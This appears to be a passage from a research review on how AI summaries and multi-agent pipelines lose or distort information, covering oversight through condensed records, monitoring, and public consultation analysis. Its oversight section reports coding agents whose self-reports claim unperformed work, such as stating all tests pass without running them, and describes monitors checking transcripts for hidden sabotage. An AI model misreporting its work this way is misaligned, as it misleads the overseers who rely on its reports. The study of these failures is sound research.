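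Tasks that involved splitting and merging scored significantly lower than other tasks in almost 15,000 single round trips with GPT-5.2. But the correlation was only −0.08, so whether a task involved splitting and merging explains less than 1% of the variation in scores. Putting a ledger back together is also easier than merging news reports, because the ledger's parts neither overlap nor contradict each other. DELEGATE-52 therefore shows how much rewriting can damage a document, but not how well models reconcile different sources.

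Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checks between the steps. The test used basic tools, so a system built for a particular kind of document might do better. Newer models might also do better. The tested version of GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and the tested version of GPT-4o is only 16 months older.

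### When losses do not simply multiply

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. If every round trip had lost the same share as the first, 56% would have been left after ten.

One reason is that some claims are more likely to be lost than others. Suppose that half of the claims in a document always survive a rewrite and the other half survive 94% of the time. The first rewrite keeps 97% on average, as in the calculation above. After 20 rewrites, about 65% of the claims are left instead of 54%, because most of the remaining claims are ones that always survive.

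Damage is also uneven across whole documents. Most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 came from a few large failures, in which a document lost at least ten points in one round trip. These failures account for 81% of GPT-5.4's losses, yet 45% of its runs had no such failure. The average score of 71.5% therefore combines many nearly intact documents with others that were badly damaged, and someone who spot-checks a few could easily see only good ones.

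The test's design also slows the losses. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so later round trips repeat earlier tasks, which does less damage than using new ones. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% when it repeated one task ten times and 66.9% when the tasks varied. With ten different tasks, the result would probably be closer to the simple calculation.

The damage also depends on what each step does. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated texts from English into another language and back. The distortion depended on how similar that language was to English and how common it was in the training data.

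Errors can also lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models made sentences sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. In one radiology report, a lung disease was one possible explanation of a finding, but the model's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

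When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one pass and 40% after five. This is less than the 67% expected if each pass had independently affected a random 20% of the sentences. Even so, a later pass without access to the original cannot detect that a "may" is missing. The scores come from a judge model, and people agree only weakly on which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

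### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Audits of finished reports can show that a cited page does not support a claim, but not which agent introduced the error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors back through Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which were the top three open deep research systems on a leading benchmark.

In all three systems, a searcher extracts or summarizes text from web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the work and produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report for the orchestrator to edit.

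Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with the inputs that this agent received, not with the original web pages. They sample sentences that need a citation, and a judge model, GPT-5 mini, checks each one as follows:

1. It looks for all the passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If they do not support all of it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside passages that have no citation. If the others no longer support the sentence, the agent has relied on uncited input.
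3. It checks the sentence's own citations. They may be missing altogether, or they may cover only some of the passages that the sentence needs.

Suppose a researcher's note on the depot fire reads: "The ministry counts 47 dead (Report B). A union says workers had reported the valve twice (Report C). The depot opened in 1998." An orchestrator that works from this note could make all four types of error:

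| Type of error | Sentence in the report | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Most of the 47 victims were on the night shift (Report B)." | The note does not mention the night shift. |
| Uncited input reliance | "The depot opened in 1998 (Report B)." | The note gives no source for the date. |
| Uncited output | "The ministry counts 47 dead." | The orchestrator dropped the citation. |
| Insufficient citations | "The ministry counts 47 dead, and a union says workers had reported the valve twice (Report B)." | The second half needs Report C. |

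An agent that faithfully repeats an earlier agent's mistake passes this test, so the mistake can be traced to its origin. In one case, a search tool's summary stated that a US Space Force office would add tracking data to shared databases, although none of the pages it summarized contained this claim. The researcher repeated the claim with links to those pages, and the orchestrator put it in the report beside citations to real articles.

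To check the automatic method, graduate students labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students labeled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had an agreement score of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic method matched the students' final labels on 76% of the sentences, an agreement score of 0.62. That is good enough to reveal large differences between agents, but differences of a few points may not be real.

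The main test used 20 research questions and roughly 110 to 200 sentences or extracts per agent. The table covers every agent except AI-Q's planner:

| System | Agent and output | Model | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher: extracts from one page | Tavily search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher: summary of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
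| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher: extracts from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher: summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
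| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Hirsch and colleagues then took the sentences in the final reports whose citations did not support them and traced each error backwards:

| System | Citation recall of the reports | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Hallucinations among the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

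MS-Agent's recall is low partly because its reports sometimes cite internal notes that readers cannot open. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources.

The tracing method tends to attribute errors to the last stage. It starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds, so if the researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method counts the error only against the orchestrator. This may help explain why the orchestrator accounts for 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, although the researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often. Another reason may be that many of the researcher's faulty sentences never reach the report.

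### Does merging itself cause the errors?

Summaries of single pages, written by GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b, had errors in 0.9% and 14.9% of the sampled sentences. Summaries of several pages, supplied by the commercial search service Tavily, had errors in 62.0%. The higher rate may come from combining pages, from the different models, or from both.

Hirsch and colleagues think a model's capability largely determines which type of error it makes. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the strongest model works as the orchestrator, and hallucinations make up a smaller share of its errors than of those made by the model in the researcher role. They call this link observational because isolating the effect of capability would require running the same system with the same model in every role.

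TrajectoryKit comes closest to such a test because all its agents use gpt-oss-20b. Its error rate rises from 14.9% for summaries of one page to 50.0% for the researcher and 92.5% for the orchestrator, and most of the errors at each stage are hallucinations. In MS-Agent, the researcher runs on a larger model than the searcher but still makes far more errors. A weak model therefore cannot fully explain the higher error rates.

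But these agents differ in more than the number of sources they combine. The researcher and the orchestrator have more to read and a harder text to write. The judge also has more text to search, so it may miss the support for a claim and wrongly report a hallucination. MS-Agent's orchestrator has a fairly low error rate despite working at a late stage, but it edits a draft, which is easier than writing one.

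Ou and Lapata offer a cleaner comparison, because they used the same model to summarize the same texts in stages and in one pass, cutting off whatever exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. The first two columns of scores show AlignScore, which measures support. The other two show how well the facts in each summary matched those in an expert's summary, which depends partly on coverage.

| Llama 3.1 model and method | Support: court files | Support: novels | Match with expert: court files | Match with expert: novels |
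|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, one pass | 79.3 | 60.7 | 42.7 | 33.2 |
| 8B, in stages | 72.9 | 55.8 | 45.5 | 37.8 |
| 70B, one pass | 77.6 | 57.9 | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| 70B, in stages | 76.3 | 57.8 | 48.2 | 42.2 |

Summarizing in stages lowered the support score of the small model's summaries by five or six points and hardly changed the large model's. A second measure of support showed almost no difference between the methods for either model. Both models' summaries matched the expert summaries better when written in stages, probably in part because staging let the models use the whole text. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, by contrast, staged summaries had lower support throughout.

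Merging probably causes some errors, and better models seem to make fewer of them. But Ou and Lapata's chunks all come from one text, so their results may be too optimistic for sources that disagree.

### Giving the writer the original passages

If notes become less reliable with each rewrite, one remedy is to let the writing agent see the original text. Hirsch and colleagues tried this with AI-Q. They replaced the researcher's notes, which had errors in 70.8% of sampled sentences, with extracts from the pages the notes cited, and gave these to the orchestrator. In a separate test, they kept the notes and added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use uncited information.

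| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |
| Notes and extra instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |

The numbers after ± are standard errors, which show how much a score might vary with a different sample of questions. This test used 50 questions, more than the main test, so the original system's recall differs from the 58.7% above. The gains in recall are about as large as the uncertainty, so they could be due to chance. The gain in precision from using extracts is more convincing. Neither change noticeably affected a separate score for report quality.

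The extra instruction reduced sentences without any citation from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but it reduced citation errors of all types only from 70% to 60%. Many of the remaining errors were therefore sentences that had only some of the citations they needed or that relied on uncited notes.

Extracts can also reduce coverage. Ou and Lapata compared two ways of using source passages in staged summaries: replacing the intermediate summaries with passages, or giving the model both. These are the results for novels with the 70B model, using passages chosen by a program trained to pick out important sentences:

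| Input to each merge | Support | Match with expert summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Passages only | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Summaries and passages | 58.5 | 45.6 |

With passages alone, the support score rose slightly, but the match with the expert summary fell by almost half. A hundred-word passage from a novel may cover only one conversation, while a summary of the same length can cover several events. Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand and found that 73% were correct when the model had both kinds of input, 59% when it had only summaries, and 49% when it had only passages. One book is a small sample, but the three types of input rank in the same order in the last column of the table.

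For a deep research system, this suggests keeping the notes as a guide to what matters and attaching the original passages so that the writer can check the wording. *SPD-RAG* (2026), which assigns one agent to each document, uses Ou and Lapata's approach to merge the agents' findings. The extra text means every merge requires more computation, and it helps only with passages that an earlier stage selected.

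## Overseeing AI systems through summaries

People who oversee AI systems, like the agent that writes a deep research report, often work from notes about a record they have not read. A developer reads a coding agent's own account of what it did, then decides whether to accept the code. Staff at an AI company look through conversations that software has grouped by topic and decide whether to suspend an account. Researchers who have tested an agent many times read a list of findings from the runs before deciding whether to release a model.

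Summaries can be much shorter than the records they cover. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model summarized records of AI agents in training, cutting each from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000. A model then condensed each batch of 36 summaries into one of about 10,000 tokens, or about 280 tokens per original record.

### From books to user accounts

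In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used staged summaries of whole novels to study how people can supervise AI on work they cannot easily check. Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the book, which would have made each piece of training data over 50 times as expensive.

A version of GPT-3 summarized books in stages, from short passages up to the whole text. At each stage, people wrote sample summaries or chose the better of two. They compared a summary only with the text the model received at that stage, so they could approve an accurate summary of an inaccurate earlier summary.

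The researchers tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each book. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people.

Wu and colleagues describe two kinds of content that this method can lose. One is a detail that seems unimportant until later, like a clue in a mystery. The other is a theme built from many small signs, such as growing resentment, where each sign is too minor for a chapter summary. An agent's misconduct could take either form. However, a person with the intermediate summaries can trace an isolated fact back to its page.

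Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to study how people use its model Claude:

1. A model summarizes each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for.
2. Software groups similar summaries by comparing their embeddings.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description.
4. A model arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and look further into any of them.

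To protect privacy, ordinary runs delete groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. Safety runs keep these small groups, and a few authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at $49 per 100,000 conversations.

In a test with about 19,500 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a similar set about harmful topics, partly because the model that wrote those conversations was evasive. These scores show that Clio gets the proportions of topics roughly right, but the tests did not measure whether an analyst would notice one unusual conversation.

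*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a second Anthropic system, which usually examines one user at a time. The company built it for the October 2024 launch of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button might come from someone testing a website or from a click farm defrauding advertisers, and only the pattern over many requests shows which.

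A model first condenses each request and response from as many as hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on the user's activity, citing typical examples. It also rates possible harm, and staff use the ratings to decide which accounts to review.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether harm had occurred. The summaries came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The post does not give the number of summaries rated.

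The check on reports about whole accounts was weaker. Reviewers read the report first, and opened the cited prompts and a random sample of others only if they agreed that the account looked suspicious. This can catch a false alarm, but not a report that wrongly makes an account look innocent.

### What condensed transcripts keep

A more direct test is whether someone can answer new questions from the condensed record alone. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to transcripts of an agent's messages, actions and results. A model turned each transcript into a "ledger", a factual account of roughly 1,100 tokens, without seeing the rules it would later check. The same model then received one rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, and judged from the ledger whether the agent had broken it. For comparison, it also judged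 from the full transcript.

The table shows how well the model told violations from innocent runs, as AUROC scores (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Agent's work | What the model had to check | Ledger | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and personal tasks | One forbidden action | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| Office and personal tasks | A rule that combines several facts | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| Customer service | One forbidden action | 0.938 | 0.830 |
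| Customer service | The same rules without the names of tools | 0.920 | 0.769 |
| Operating a computer | Hidden sabotage | 0.770 | 0.896 |

The ledger did significantly better on four of eight sets of rules about recorded actions, and there was no significant difference on the other four. Checking eight rules on an office transcript with the ledger took about a fifth as many tokens, including those used to write the ledger.

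The gain is partly due to the weakness of the reader, Gemma-4-12B, a small open model. When Gemma listed the relevant actions before judging the full transcript, the ledger no longer had a significant advantage. A larger model with the full transcript beat the ledger on two of the eight sets.

The ledger did worse when the evidence was in long files or command outputs, as in the computer tasks. It also did worse on rules about the content of messages, such as whether an email revealed private information. In some customer service cases, it recorded an action but not whether the agent or the customer had taken it.

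The ledger's format also made a large difference. Across 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, the prose ledger kept that detail with the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for a ledger with fixed sections. In one case, the fixed-section ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost an amount needed to apply a spending rule.

An agent's own report usually covers only a small part of what it did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Many of the unmentioned actions may be routine, such as opening files, and the study did not rank actions by importance.

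The false claims are more worrying. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. One report stated "All tests pass" although the agent had never run the tests. The 99 claims came from cases that simple matching rules could not settle, so the overall rate of unsupported claims may be lower. Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it.

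### The argument from rare events

These results bear on a general argument against relying on summaries for oversight:

1. People cannot read everything that AI systems do, so they read condensed records.
2. They can act only on what those records preserve.
3. The events that matter most are rare.
4. Condensing a record favors what is frequent.
5. Oversight through summaries will therefore tend to miss the events that matter most.

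People cannot read everything that AI agents produce. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyzed one test of AI research skills in which the agents generated about 13 million tokens, which would take about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. But people can read every instance of something that software can recognize. Among the 356,000 actions in the coding sessions, a simple search found 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as recursive deletions, and a person could check all of them.

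People who don't open the original can act only on what the record preserves, and they may overlook some of that too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In the first, twelve people asked an agent to work out a family's savings on aquarium passes. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, although the interface listed the agent's steps.

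The important events are rare for only some kinds of harm. The irreversible commands made up 0.3% of actions, and most were probably legitimate. But a click farm does harm through repetition, which summaries make easier to see. Clio found a network of accounts that all asked for search engine keywords on one topic, although no single conversation broke the rules.

Monitoring is also harder when violations are rare, however the record is condensed. At a setting meant to flag at most 10% of innocent runs, the model with the ledger caught 60% of violations of rules that combine several facts. If one run in 1,000 broke such a rule, then in 100,000 runs the model would catch 60 of the 100 violations and raise up to about 10,000 false alarms. The published scores do not reflect this problem because violations are far more common in the tests. For example, half of the office transcripts contained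 a hidden harmful task.

Clio fits the claim that condensing favors frequent content, since it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not useful for identifying rare" behaviors, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Keeping small groups in safety runs helps only if a rare conversation gets its own group and that group has an accurate title. Some titles for groups of flagged conversations were too general about the type of harm.

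The claim is weaker for a summarizer that has instructions about what to look for. Anthropic's monitor for computer use has a list of harms and an instruction to flag other harmful behavior too. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. Even in Clio, when a summary of a long conversation left out some of the user's requests, it typically kept the more harmful ones. Recording every action, as in the ledgers, whether or not it looks important, may also keep rare events from being lost.

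Instructing a summarizer to look for misconduct helps less when nobody has anticipated the harm and each step looks innocuous on its own. None of these studies varied how often an event occurred and measured whether the summary still mentioned it, so the size of the effect is unknown. Figures from news summaries cannot be used to estimate it, because those summarizers had a different task and were not told to look for misconduct.

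### What checks cost and catch

Links from a summary to the raw record mainly save time. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web tasks that agents had carried out and found that only 25% of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their system picks out the relevant web pages and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same search terms and filters. It found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, so a reviewer who relied on it would miss some evidence.

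Fourteen people then checked agents' answers with this system and with an ordinary interface that had source links. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with the new system and 168 with the ordinary one. When the agent was wrong, they reached the right answer in 68% of cases with the new system and 61% with the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance.

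Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues got a similar result when they tested a new interface in their last study. The twelve participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A link lets a reviewer check what a summary includes but doesn't show what the summary left out.

Listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions may help with that. In the middle study, people recognized 65% of wrong answers with such a list, 52% with a cited summary and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The list took about two minutes longer per task than the flowchart. The comparison is rough because each format was used with different tasks, and the researchers prepared all the formats by hand.

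Comparing independent summaries requires at least one more pass over the record for each summary. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times by type of research activity. All five labels matched for 82% of outputs, and the disagreements showed reviewers where to look more closely. But one model can miss the same thing in all five passes. Only two outputs received the label for forming hypotheses, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that a missing label is weak evidence that the behavior was absent. Disagreements between different models might be more useful, although different models also make many of the same errors. None of these studies measured how many omissions comparing summaries reveals.

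Reading randomly chosen originals can reveal an omission that every summary shares, but it is expensive when the event is rare. If a share $f$ of runs contains a serious event, the chance that a sample of $n$ runs includes at least one is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If an event occurs in one run in 300, a person would have to read about 900 runs to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. The office transcripts had a median length of 27,800 tokens, or roughly 80 minutes of reading, so reading 900 of them would take one person about 1,250 hours. The reader would also have to recognize the event.

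A reviewer can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from runs with irreversible actions or conflicting summaries, as long as some of the sample comes from runs that look ordinary. These checks require someone to keep the originals. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organizations to do so even after writing ledgers, because a fact missing from a ledger is missing from every later check. They also recommend that a person read the full transcript before making a decision with serious consequences.

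## Policy drafting and public consultation

Governments also collect more text than their officials can read. The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Language models can help with three tasks that officials and contractors have traditionally done by hand:

- Sorting: deciding which themes each response mentions.
- Writing the account: telling ministers and the public what people said.
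- Drafting the rule: turning a policy decision into legal text and explaining the reasons for it.

A good score on one policy drafting or consultation task is weak evidence that a model will do well on the next. Suppose that after the depot fire, the ministry proposes yearly valve inspections and asks for comments. One person writes, "Inspections are fine, but they won't help if managers ignore what workers report." A model could correctly sort this comment under "inspections" and "workers' reports" but still misrepresent it in a summary by simply counting the writer as a supporter. Even a perfect summary of all the comments would not show whether the draft rule gives inspectors the powers they need.

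### Sorting responses into themes

The Incubator for AI, a team within the UK government, built a sorting tool called Consult. DSIT's *Consult*, a record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, describes how the tool worked at the time, using GPT-4o:

1. The model labels each written answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
2. It lists the themes it finds in batches of answers.
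3. It merges similar themes and rewrites them in neutral language.
4. It assigns each answer to any number of themes and gives a reason.

Before the last step, the officials who run the consultation can add, edit or remove themes.

To test the last step, evaluators compare Consult's themes for an answer with a reviewer's. For a single answer, the F1 score works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{themes both chose}}{2 \times \text{themes both chose} + \text{themes only Consult chose} + \text{themes only the reviewer chose}}.$$

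If Consult chooses themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The evaluators average the scores over all answers except those for which neither Consult nor the reviewer chose a theme.

Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, with over 2,000 responses to six questions. Officials also reviewed every response and agreed with Consult most of the time, with an F1 score of 0.76. The UK government press release *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* calls the results "nearly identical", which describes the overall ranking of themes better than the sorting of individual responses.

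A larger test used a 2025 consultation on health and disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions in two phases:

| Phase | Answers | Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17,000 | Two reviewers with each other | 65% | 0.710 |
| Second | 70,738 | Consult with one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |

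The evaluation concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other, and that it sorts at least as well as a human process.

### Did the tool's answer influence the reviewers?

Reviewers in both phases saw the themes that Consult had selected and changed the ones they disagreed with. Seeing these selections could have anchored the reviewers, leading them to accept themes they would not have chosen themselves. The evaluation had no group of reviewers who worked without Consult's answer, so it could not measure this effect.

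The design also makes the main result likely even without anchoring. Suppose Consult ticks theme A, one reviewer adds B, and another adds C. Each reviewer's answer has an F1 of 0.67 against Consult's but only 0.5 against the other reviewer's, because the reviewers' answers differ by both sets of edits and Consult's differs from each by only one. Reviewers will therefore agree more with Consult than with each other unless they tend to make the same corrections. The result suggests that Consult was not making obvious mistakes that everyone fixed in the same way, but it does not show that Consult sorts as well as a person.

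The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. A clearer list of themes would probably make any two readers agree more. Scores differed greatly between phases for a separate set of responses, which people had submitted through a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 or so that they scored against each other, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86. The low first-phase scores also show that reviewers were willing to change Consult's answers.

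An earlier and much smaller test compared Consult with two policy advisers, who each labeled 200 responses to each of three questions. A senior adviser decided on the correct labels. Consult's themes matched the senior adviser's for 62% of responses, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. DSIT points out that this measure gives no credit for partial matches. The two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that themes are open to interpretation. Consult took 3 minutes, and the advisers took 6 hours.

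In the welfare test, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. The Incubator for AI suggests that reviewers were more inclined than Consult to include themes. The result can also be described as Consult missing themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. The median review took 19 seconds, and anchoring on Consult's output may have led reviewers to overlook further omissions, since a missing theme is harder to notice than a wrong one.

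### What theme counts leave out

The evaluation also checked whether the reviewers' changes affected which themes were most common. On average, themes moved by half a place in the ranking, and only 4 of 140 moved by more than two places. This is good evidence that Consult can identify the most common themes. But the check excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, so it doesn't show how well Consult identifies rare concerns.

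Reviewers marked 4.5% of answers "None of the above" because the answers made a point that no theme covered. That equals about 3,200 answers in the second phase. The rate was about 4.4% for people both with and without a disability, which is reassuring for a consultation on disability benefits. Still, someone would have to read those answers to find out whether any raised a serious problem.

Neutral themes also identify a subject without showing what people think about it. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, "freedom of choice" could cover both the view that adults should decide for themselves and the view that advertising makes it harder for children to choose freely. Consult records agreement or disagreement separately, but that label applies to the whole answer, so it cannot show that someone supports valve inspections while doubting they will help.

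The list of themes depends on human choices. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a study in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge used four methods to analyze 63 United Nations documents about AI.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents. | The most depth, including assumptions that the texts did not state |
| A statistical model grouped words that occur together. | 14 rough topics, without quotations |
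| Analysts used a custom version of GPT-4 with written instructions. | 713 codes with quotations, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes |
| A program sent each document to a GPT model. | 473 codes with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to 9 |

All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security. The program produced so many themes because it analyzed each document separately. The researchers reduced the 57 themes to 9 by deciding which ones counted as the same, and these decisions determined which themes appeared in the final analysis. In the valve consultation, merging "workers' reports" into "workplace safety" would hide the trade union's main complaint, even if every response were under the right heading.

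Turobov and Coyle recommend the custom GPT-4 method, in which the model does the initial coding and analysts develop the themes. They also want every analysis to have written instructions that others can inspect. Their study compares the kinds of output the methods produce but does not establish which method is most accurate. Official documents are also more polished than answers from the public.

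### Writing the account

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025) tested summaries of public opinion. Three thousand people in the United States answered ten opinion questions, 300 people per question, on topics such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries, each based on a sample of these opinions.

Another 4,500 people then rated the summaries. Each person wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four points: how well it reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The raters' own opinions were not among those summarized, so their ratings show whether people recognized their views in a summary but not whether the model had left out something they had submitted.

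To compare 18 models, the researchers trained a small judge model to predict these ratings from the question, one person's opinion and the summary. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The 18 models' average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models represent minority opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. All 18 models represented people who answered "yes" less well than the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 for the question on tariffs and about 0.02 for a question on how AI had changed people's lives, which equal about 0.6 and 0.2 points on the five-point scale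 that the human raters used.

The researchers also used software to find opinions with an unusual meaning, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 lower. On the two questions where the researchers compared the groups, the people with unusual opinions and the people who considered themselves a minority overlapped by less than 10%.

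The gap is consistent, but its size is hard to interpret. The judge model produced these scores, and it may rate unusual or hesitant opinions lower regardless of what the summary contains. One person in the self-described minority had written only that they were unsure about tariffs and more data was needed. Some gap is also appropriate, because giving every view equal space would create false balance. The study did not include human-written summaries, so it cannot show how large the gap would be in a good summary.

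A summary can mention a rare view without exaggerating its support, for example by stating that 3 of 1,000 people raised an objection. Methods that keep only the majority's position, such as the belief merging used for film reviews, would omit the objection. Omitting it matters more in a consultation than in a poll, because one person's objection may reveal a flaw in the proposal that nobody else has noticed.

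### Accurate about the responses, wrong about the public

In October 2023, the UK government consulted the public on plans to reduce smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath analyzed the consultation in a 2026 paper in *Tobacco Control*, which the University of Bath summarizes in *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). The health department had judged 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) to be fraudulent.

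Removing these responses reversed the result, according to the fuller account in Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026):

| Responses counted | Result on disposable vapes |
|---|---|
| All 118,756 | 81.3% against restrictions |
| The 27,921 judged genuine | 79.6% in favor of restrictions |

A summary that gave each response equal weight could have reported that four in five opposed the restrictions. The sources would have supported this claim, but it would still have been wrong about what people thought, because most of the responses did not come from real respondents.

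A model that reads only the answers may have no way to detect this. The department looked for responses that did not fit the order a person would complete the form in. It also noted that many responses were duplicates sent at high frequency from a few internet addresses. Much of this evidence is in the technical records, which someone has to check before a model summarizes the answers.

The flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, so Consult would have had no text to sort, and the case does not show that fake text fooled a language model. The paper also does not establish that anyone used AI to produce the responses, although The Guardian described them as the work of AI bots. Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification because the department refused to release the technical data. The 79.6% figure describes only people who chose to respond, who may differ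 from the general public.

Responses written with AI on behalf of real people are harder to classify. After an investigation, two Dutch news outlets reported that AI generated about 30% of the responses to a European Commission consultation on tobacco rules (Torbidoni, *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, July 2026). Philip Morris had offered the public an AI tool for writing responses. DutchNews.nl's *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports that the company called its campaign "a legitimate contribution" and denied steering the responses. A group of lung specialists said the tool helped opponents of the rules and offered nothing to supporters.

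A thousand people who each approve a text written by the same tool may all hold the view it expresses, but they have not come up with a thousand separate arguments. A summary can make this clear by giving the number of people and describing the shared argument once. Campaigns can generate large numbers of responses even without AI. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, they accounted for 665,989 of 668,433 responses.

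The account should also state how many responses officials excluded and why. A passage in the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* says the government "received nearly 28,000 responses", a figure that leaves out over 90,000 responses the department identified as fraudulent. The government's report explains how the department identified them, but a reader of that passage alone would not know about them.

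### Drafting the rule

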